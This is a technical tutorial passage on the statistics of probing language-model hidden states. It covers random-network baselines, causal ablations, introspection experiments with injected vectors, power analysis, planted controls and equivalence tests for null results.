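Rubin and colleagues' experiment without a prompt showed that a network with random weights can carry a signal a long way. Recovering the signal from a trained model is therefore not enough to show that training is responsible.

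*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing every such result against random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Their test works like a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The experimenter gives the same architecture new random weights many times, repeats the whole probing procedure on each network, and calculates the p-value with the same formula. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the 5% significance threshold. Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks for each of three probing tasks.

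| Target | Model | Against guessing | Against 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better | No layer better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Better, even before the first layer | Only the final layers clearly better |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Words such as "dreadful" reveal much of a review's sentiment on their own, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to use. The pretrained model's advantage also grew in later layers, although it never became significant. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about parts of speech, arguing that what matters is how much the trained model adds to what was already readable from the tokens.

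The place-name experiment randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Because the embeddings were trained in both cases, this comparison tests what the layers contribute; testing the contribution of the whole model would have required randomising the embeddings too.

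The running example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In a random network, attention tends to be spread fairly evenly, so the state at position 60 contains a small share of every earlier token. Such a mixture probably preserves the number of 1s in the code better than their order. If a probe could read only this number, it would guess among the codes with the same number of 1s. There are seven possible numbers, from 0 to 6, and the probe's average accuracy would be

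Σ (6 choose k)/64 × 1/(6 choose k) = 7/64 ≈ 10.9%.

A rate of 10.9% without training the model is seven times the rate of blind guessing. The 20% at position 60 would still be higher, but only the gap between 20% and 10.9% would be evidence that the training had an effect.

Other baselines can be harder to beat than random networks. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied Qwen3-32B acting as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent makes a series of tool calls, such as looking up a customer and then the customer's order. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states at two calls to predict whether the output of the earlier call supplied an input to the later one. They used 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations, and no conversation appeared in both the training and test sets.

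| Information given to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position of the two calls only | 0.792 |
| Position and states from a random network | 0.738 |
| Tool names and distance between the calls, with position | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Position and states from the trained network | 0.869 |

Adding the random network's states to the positions made the probe worse, presumably because it had 10,240 more numbers to overfit. That drop accounts for part of the 0.131 difference between the trained and random networks, a difference that Sun and Kazakov attribute to training. The trained states improve on position alone by 0.077, and on position, names and text together by 0.039. These smaller gains are better estimates of what the trained states add, and both are statistically significant.

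When the code is assigned at random, position and tool names cannot predict the label, so the experimenter doesn't need baselines that use them. The experimenter still needs to compare the model with random networks, and should choose the probe's penalty separately for each network so that a poor setting doesn't put one at a disadvantage.

### Encoded without being needed

Even if training made a signal easier to read, the signal may not be useful to the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on tasks for which a particular feature was useless.

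Their synthetic task used pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long. The network had to say whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter, in one of four ways:

- *Noise.* Half of all strings, chosen at random, contained a c.
- *Uncorrelated.* The first string of a pair contained a c if it began with a. This was unrelated to the right answer.
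- *Partial.* Any string that began with a contained a c, so the c could partly replace the first letter as a clue.
- *Full.* Both strings contained a c whenever the right answer was "same", so the c gave away the answer.

They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 pairs of each kind, froze it, and trained an MLP probe to detect the c from the network's summary of a string. The probe scored considerably above chance in all four conditions, including the one where the c was pure noise. Smaller networks, with as few as 10 units, did the main task equally well but preserved less information about the c. Making the probe larger did not reliably raise its score.

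Ravichander and colleagues found the same with real sentences. The networks had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. In others, every subject or every object was singular. The table gives the accuracy of probes on a network that averaged its recurrent states. Guessing would give 50%. "Varied" refers to ordinary training data of the same size.

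| Property | Pretrained embeddings, varied | Pretrained embeddings, constant | New embeddings, varied | New embeddings, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training hardly changed how well a probe could read it. Most of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, since accuracy fell sharply when the networks had to learn their own. Even then, accuracy stayed well above 50%.

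These are small networks from before transformers became standard, but the noise condition closely resembles a random injected signal. A probe that recovers a random code from position 60 may have found information that the model retains but does not need.

### Removing what the probe found

To test whether the model uses a signal, the experimenter must change the signal and see whether the model's output changes. In the running example, no part of the output should depend on the code, since the passages continue as ordinary text. The experimenter would have to add a task, such as asking at the end of the passage for the code's third bit.

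The usual intervention is to remove the direction that a linear probe reads. If w is a unit vector in that direction, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probed small transformers trained on nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Probes could partly read from the hidden states how deeply the current bracket is nested and how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. In the basic model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

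Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two main dimensions for distance did not lower it either, whereas removing two random dimensions lowered it by 0.197. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second of the model's two layers lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

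The attention result is strong evidence that the model uses that connection. The evidence that it does not use depth or distance is weaker. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with a two-dimensional example. Suppose that a state records a bit y twice, as h = (y, y), and that the probe reads the first number. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second number. If the model reads the first number, its performance collapses even though the state still contains y. If the model reads the second, its performance stays the same even though it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

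Jiang found this pattern in five kinds of small network, including transformers and recurrent networks, trained to track the parity of a bit string, the nesting depth of brackets or the result of a series of permutations. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe, and its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. In a transformer trained on brackets, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, although the new probe still scored 100%.

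A better test keeps going. The experimenter trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Then the experimenter removes all these directions from the running model at once and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Jiang measures the damage as

(original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance),

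so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing.

For parity and permutations, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 0.049. Removing the whole set lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.039. The states that had looked unimportant were therefore essential to the task. In one training run, however, removing 23 directions stopped linear probes from reading the parity, but the model still solved the task, so it must have relied on something else.

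This test also has limits. In many of Jiang's cases, a probe still beat chance after the procedure had removed its maximum of 100 directions. The small networks had only 128 dimensions, and on nesting depth, the transformer lost 0.586 when Jiang removed 100 random directions. Jiang therefore compared the networks on that task after removing 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.829 when these were the probes' directions and 0.038 when they were random. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear trace may survive.

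Sharma and colleagues do not report retraining their probes after the removal. They also trained the probes on the final layer's output, which comes after the attention step that finds the opening bracket. In a further experiment, they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine attention in that step. Removing eight dimensions lowered the share of attention on the correct bracket by 0.778. The model probably does use this information, but earlier than the main experiment tested.

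### Swapping one code for another

With an injected signal, an experimenter can intervene on the model without relying on a probe's direction. The experimenter runs the same passage with two codes that differ only in the third bit, then copies the state at position 60 from one run into the other. Since the passage is identical, any difference between the two states comes from that bit. If the model's answer changes to match the copied state, the model uses the information at position 60. If the answer stays the same, the model may have read the bit directly from position 43, where it entered.

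Sun and Kazakov made a similar swap between two of their agent's conversations. Copying the states at an earlier tool call changed a probe's output at a later, unaltered point for every layer from 14 on, but the agent still called the same tool. The information therefore affected later hidden states, but the experiment did not show that it controlled the agent's behaviour.

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model implements a particular algorithm. To test this, they look for a map from the hidden state to the algorithm's variables. They then change one variable, map the result back to a hidden state, and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's would. The success rate is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

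*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test means little if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, there is a map that matches one to the other. One of these assumptions is that different inputs lead to different states, which the injectivity theorem establishes. A powerful enough map can identify the whole input from the state, run the algorithm itself, and choose a new state that makes the network give the required output.

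Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task, which was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. A map's complexity may therefore be informative even when its accuracy is not, but there is no agreed way to weigh the two against each other.

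An experimenter who wants to show that a model uses an injected code should therefore restrict the map in advance, for instance to linear maps, and run the same search on random networks. Copying the whole state needs no map, so it avoids the problem, but it cannot show which part of the state matters.

### Asking the model

If a code is written in the text, a correct answer shows only that the model can read. Researchers who study whether models can report on their internal states therefore inject vectors into the hidden states, which leaves the text unchanged.

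In their nine-sentence experiment, Rubin and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's own answers, using saved versions of OLMo 3 32B from seven points in pretraining and the released base model. In each prompt, they told the model that one or more of the sentences might be altered internally, and at the end they asked which one. The model's answer was the digit from 1 to 9 that it rated most likely at the final token. The probe used the layer 24 hidden state at that same token.

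Each of the three rounds used 40 passages, with every passage injected at all nine positions, for a total of 360 trials. The probe trained on 288 trials at a time, and all nine versions of a passage stayed on the same side of the train-test split. The main comparison used a dose of 4 at layer 0.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
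| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, a probe with shuffled labels scored 11.3%, so the architecture alone made the location partly readable. Training then made the location much easier to read. At a dose of 1, the probe's accuracy also rose, from 18.3% to 76.9% over the first 8.4 billion tokens. The model could not yet report the location at that stage, but it learned to later in pretraining, without any fine-tuning as an assistant.

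The comparison is not quite even, because the probe had 288 labelled examples to learn from and the model had none. After training on 8.4 billion tokens, the model may have been unable to answer any question about a numbered list, so its failure may not be specific to injections. A model that gave the same answer to all nine versions of each passage would score exactly 11.1%. Rubin and colleagues also chose the layer and dose after seeing the results, to suit the released model's answers. With an injection at layer 6, the released model scored only 37.7% and the probe 83.1%.

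The probe's high scores show that a linear classifier can find the altered sentence from the hidden states, so the model may be able to find it without a general ability to inspect its own computation. The scores do not show that the model relies on the same features as the probe.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such reporting ability. He tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters on questions from 12 standard benchmarks. He altered the hidden states at layer 16 and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In matching sham runs, he asked the same question without altering them.

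For Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two most thoroughly tested models, 11,216 pairs of runs gave an AUROC of 0.5007. Even allowing for sampling error, the advantage over guessing was below 0.0015. A linear probe on the same layer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. At layers 20 and 24, the probes made no errors.

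These probe scores come from only 48 test states, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Ferrara also averaged the states over all positions in the prompt, so the probes could have relied on the altered tokens, where an injection is almost trivial to detect. Their success in later layers shows that a trace of the injection persisted to those layers, but not that it reached the token from which the model writes its answer.

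The form of the question may explain much of the difference from studies in which models do report injections. To choose among sentences, a model needs only a slight preference for the right one, whereas its answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on how readily it says "yes". In the LawZero study, one model located disturbances well but almost never said that a sentence was disturbed. Hahami and colleagues' 88% was for choosing among ten sentences. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of Ferrara's eight models, so model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, though Ferrara obtained few usable answers from that model.

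Ferrara's results for Qwen fit this explanation. In essentially every run, Qwen answered that nothing had changed, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from sham ones. But some information about the alteration still reached the output, since Qwen's stated confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered its states. That confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

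A small amount of training also changed the answer. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen on 400 altered runs, each with a different random direction, and 400 sham runs, then tested it on 100 new directions and 100 sham runs. Qwen reported all 100 alterations and raised no false alarms. This shows that his test can detect a model that reports injections, and that Qwen's earlier failure was not due to a lack of information.

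Even a perfect report doesn't show how the model produced it. Ferrara distinguishes between a model that represents the change to its state and reports it, and one whose altered state directly makes certain words more likely. He suggests testing this with progressively weaker injections. If the model still correctly reports injections too weak to measurably change its other output, the second explanation becomes less likely.

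## When the probe finds nothing

Suppose the probe for the third bit is right on 243 of the 480 test passages, or 50.6%. The bit may still have reached position 60. According to Braun's summary of Yonatan Belinkov's survey of probing research, such a result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen point. The result has at least five possible explanations.

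| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The state contains no trace of the bit | Change the bit and see whether the state changes |
| The trace is too weak for the sample | Calculate the smallest effect the test would usually detect |
| The probe cannot read the format | Try an MLP probe or different labels |
| The trace is in another layer or position | Repeat the readout elsewhere |
| The probe did not train | Inspect the training loss |

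The experimenter can check for a trace without a probe by running one passage with two codes that differ only in the third bit and comparing the states at position 60. If the states are identical, the bit has not reached that position, perhaps because of a bug in the injection. In the running example, the states will almost surely differ, by the injectivity theorem, so a score of 50.6% means that the probe failed to read a bit that was there.

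### Too few trials

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. San Diego State University's *Power and Sample size for Proportion Data* derives the number of trials needed to distinguish a true accuracy p₁ from a chance level p₀. Rearranged, the formula is

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, which sets how far above chance a score must be to count as significant. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, which leaves room for bad luck when the effect is real. Detecting 55% against 50% therefore takes

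n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05]² ≈ 620

independent trials. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so detecting 52.5% takes about 2,470.

With 480 test passages, the probe needs 259 correct answers to be significantly above chance. If its true accuracy is 55%, it will reach that score only about 69% of the time. Pooling the six bit probes makes it easier to detect whether any trace of the code has arrived. If none has, their 2,880 predictions are equivalent to independent coin flips, and the pooled test has 80% power once the average accuracy reaches about 52.3%. For the stricter question of whether the state records bits in a format that extends to new codes, the 480 passages may be equivalent to only 123 independent trials, as calculated earlier. The accuracy would then have to be about 61% for the test to have 80% power.

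The smallest effect that a two-sided test detects with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.5 for a one-sided test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses this shortcut, which also works for other measures, such as AUROC.

### A format the probe cannot read

If the model stores the first bit and then only whether each later bit differs from the one before, the third bit is the parity of three stored values. A linear least-squares probe for that bit would score about 50%, however many passages the experimenter ran. But a linear probe with 64 labels could still identify every code, because each code has a different combination of stored values. This is a good reason to train both kinds of probe.

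Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello moves, is a similar case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy in every layer. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the model encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc's colour is therefore the XOR of its "mine" or "yours" label and the player to move, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features.

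*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the Othello case to show that whether a representation looks linear depends on how the researcher defines the feature. It also lists circular representations of weekdays and spiral representations of numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues report that earlier probes had low accuracy on numbers, which suggested that models represent them imprecisely, but that later probes based on waves read them almost perfectly.

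### Two targets at one position

Han and colleagues studied a null result in detail, using the logic puzzles from their test of probe capacity but letting the model write out its reasoning. A probe that can read the final answer partway through the reasoning may only be detecting the next word, though researchers often interpret its success as evidence that the model has already decided. The reasoning names several candidates, and just before a name appears, the hidden state must contain what the model needs to write it. If that candidate is also the final answer, the probe can read the answer there even if the model hasn't yet decided.

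To separate the two, Han and colleagues found the first place where a wrong candidate appeared in the text before the right one had. They took the hidden state one token earlier and trained the same small probe on it twice, once to predict the candidate about to be written and once to predict the final answer. They used only puzzles that the model solved, which gave 353 states from Qwen3.5-4B. The probe predicted the next candidate with .966 accuracy (.234 by guessing) and the final answer with .221 accuracy (.186 by guessing).

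The low score for the final answer was ambiguous. It was 1.70 standard errors above guessing, which would just pass a one-sided test at the 5% level but missed the stricter threshold Han and colleagues had set, three standard errors above guessing, or about .248 for this set. In a larger set of 883 states, the accuracy was .232, which passed the three-standard-error threshold, but that set included places where the text had already named the answer. Han and colleagues therefore can't say whether the weak signal was absent from the smaller set or the set was too small for the probe to detect it.

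The results also depended heavily on layer and position. At layer 16, the probe could read neither target, but at layer 20 it predicted the next candidate with an accuracy of .906. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote the final answer in its conclusion, the probe's accuracy on that answer was .182. It rose to .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before. An experimenter who had probed only layer 16, or only the position 16 tokens before the answer, would have missed signals that were easy to read at a nearby layer or position.

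### Planting a known signal

A planted positive control tests whether the probe would have found a signal of known size. The experimenter adds the signal to the same hidden states, retrains the probe and checks whether its accuracy rises. Han and colleagues planted the model's own vector for the correct answer, taken from the same layer, at full size and at about a tenth and a thirtieth of that size. They repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and with logical deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark.

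| Task and model | Guessing | Nothing planted | 1/30 dose | 1/10 dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B | .186 | .221 | .249 | .317 | .975 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | .192 | .240 | .217 | .289 | .867 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen3.5-4B | .173 | .166 | – | .177 | .879 |

On the puzzles, a tenth of the full dose raised the probe's score above its score with no planted signal in both models, so the probe could detect this kind of signal. In Llama, the smallest dose gave a lower score than no planted signal, even though the planted signal was added to whatever was already there. With 308 states, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so this difference is probably noise. On BIG-Bench Hard, the probe did not detect the one-tenth dose, so its failure to find a natural signal there is much less informative.

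Even if the probe detects the planted signal, failing to find a natural one only limits how strong a signal like the planted one could be. Han and colleagues can conclude that any natural signal along their planted direction is probably weak, but the model might encode the answer in another direction or nonlinearly.

In the running example, the experimenter could plant 64 random directions at position 60, one for each code. This would be an easy test, since even a small dose stands out along a random direction. The same dose could be much harder to detect along a direction where the states already vary a lot with the carrier text. The experimenter should plant signals in both kinds of direction and lower the dose until the probe fails.

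The planted and natural signals also need a common scale. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) used 15 measurements of partly trained networks to match networks from separate runs that would respond alike to a change in training. The measurements improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions did at least as well. When Truong planted a known signal, the method could distinguish it from the placebos at a dose of 1 but not at 0.5. Planting also increased the spread of the measurements, so Truong converted the doses to the scale of the original data. On that scale, the detection threshold was 0.710 and the natural signal only 0.092. A strong signal of the planted kind is therefore unlikely, but Truong claims nothing about signals below the threshold.

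### When the control fails first

Han and colleagues also tested whether a probe could read a model's final answer before the model began to reason. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, and first planted vectors that represented the text of the correct option. The options were often close in meaning, and the probe did not recover the planted signal well enough to meet the standard they had set. They recorded the attempt as uninformative.

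They then replaced the text vectors with four fixed vectors, one for each position in the list of options. The probe recovered the planted answer with an accuracy of 1.000 at full dose and .882 at a tenth of that dose. They scored the natural states only after this check, and the accuracy was .266, compared with .250 for guessing and .276 for always choosing the most common position. The order matters because an experimenter who has already seen a null result may be too willing to accept a weak control.

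*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also tested its method on planted directions before examining real ones, in this case to measure how steeply a model's loss grows along each direction. The method had to return about 2 for one planted direction and more than 3 for another, and it returned 2.00 and 4.00. The real directions then all gave about 2. Since the method had already returned 4.00 for a planted direction, it was implausible that it could only return 2.

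The MMLU result applies to one small probe at one position and layer. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and used a probe that could attend to all the text so far. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option, this probe predicted the final answer with accuracy 40 percentage points above the baseline. The model, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear which of these differences made the answer readable.

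### Probes that do not train or transfer

Han and colleagues tried the same larger kind of probe on the logic puzzles, but it often failed to learn the next candidate. With Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of the 12 probes. With Qwen3-8B, one of the three training runs at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with. The final losses were between 1.80 and 1.91, about what uniform guessing would give. They had decided in advance that a probe whose training loss did not fall would provide no result, so they did not calculate these probes' accuracies. Their much smaller probe had read the next candidate almost perfectly in the main experiment, so the hidden states probably did contain the information.

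In the running example, the linear probe can memorise its training codes, so its training loss should fall well below 6 bits even when there is no signal. If it doesn't, the training has failed or the penalty is too strong.

A probe can also train well and then fail on a different kind of text. Rubin and colleagues trained probes to locate an injection in numbered lists, then froze them. The frozen probes still worked on new numbered lists but did no better than chance when the numbering was gone.

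A shift in the hidden states could cause such a failure. If the new layout adds the same vector s to every state, the probe's scores change from Wh + b to Wh + Ws + b. If Ws is large enough, the probe picks the same label every time and is right one time in nine. A new probe trained on the unnumbered text might read the location as well as before. Rubin and colleagues therefore do not treat the failed transfer as evidence that the information was absent.

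Training the probe on more varied text can help. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that number probes trained on ordinary prose also worked on arithmetic prompts, while probes trained on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to prose.

### From "not detected" to an upper bound

A score that is not significantly above chance may still be compatible with a useful effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained "no effect", and almost all of them drew this conclusion from a non-significant result.

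An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter and tests whether the data rule it out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, but an experimenter who only wants to exclude a readable signal can use just the upper one. Suppose the smallest accuracy of interest on one bit is 55%. If the true accuracy were that high, the probe would get 245 or fewer of the 480 passages right less than 5% of the time.

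| Correct answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 245 or fewer | The probe's true accuracy is below 55% |
| 246–258 | Undetermined |
| 259 or more | The probe's true accuracy is above 50% |

The score of 243 therefore excludes 55%. Equivalently, the upper end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 54.4%. With 250 correct answers, the experimenter could neither claim a signal nor exclude 55%.

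A probe that is only guessing scores 245 or lower about 69% of the time. Raising this to 80% again takes about 620 independent trials. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about showing that compression has not harmed a model, makes the general point that an equivalence test determines how large a sample is needed to support a claim of no difference.

The experimenter should choose the limit before seeing the data. Alternatively, the experimenter can report the smallest effect that the data exclude, as Ferrara did for his models' self-reports. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. It calls the result inconclusive if the bound is too wide to exclude effects that matter.

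Han and colleagues say their MMLU result is not an equivalence test, but their figures imply a bound. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the upper limit for the accuracy of .266 is about .287. For the final answer in Qwen's puzzles, the upper limit is about .257, slightly above the .249 that the probe scored with the smallest planted dose. The probe could therefore have missed a natural signal of about that strength because of sampling error.

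These limits apply to the probe's accuracy, not to the information in the hidden state. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information the hidden state must contain for a probe to reach a given accuracy, but a low accuracy does not imply a maximum.
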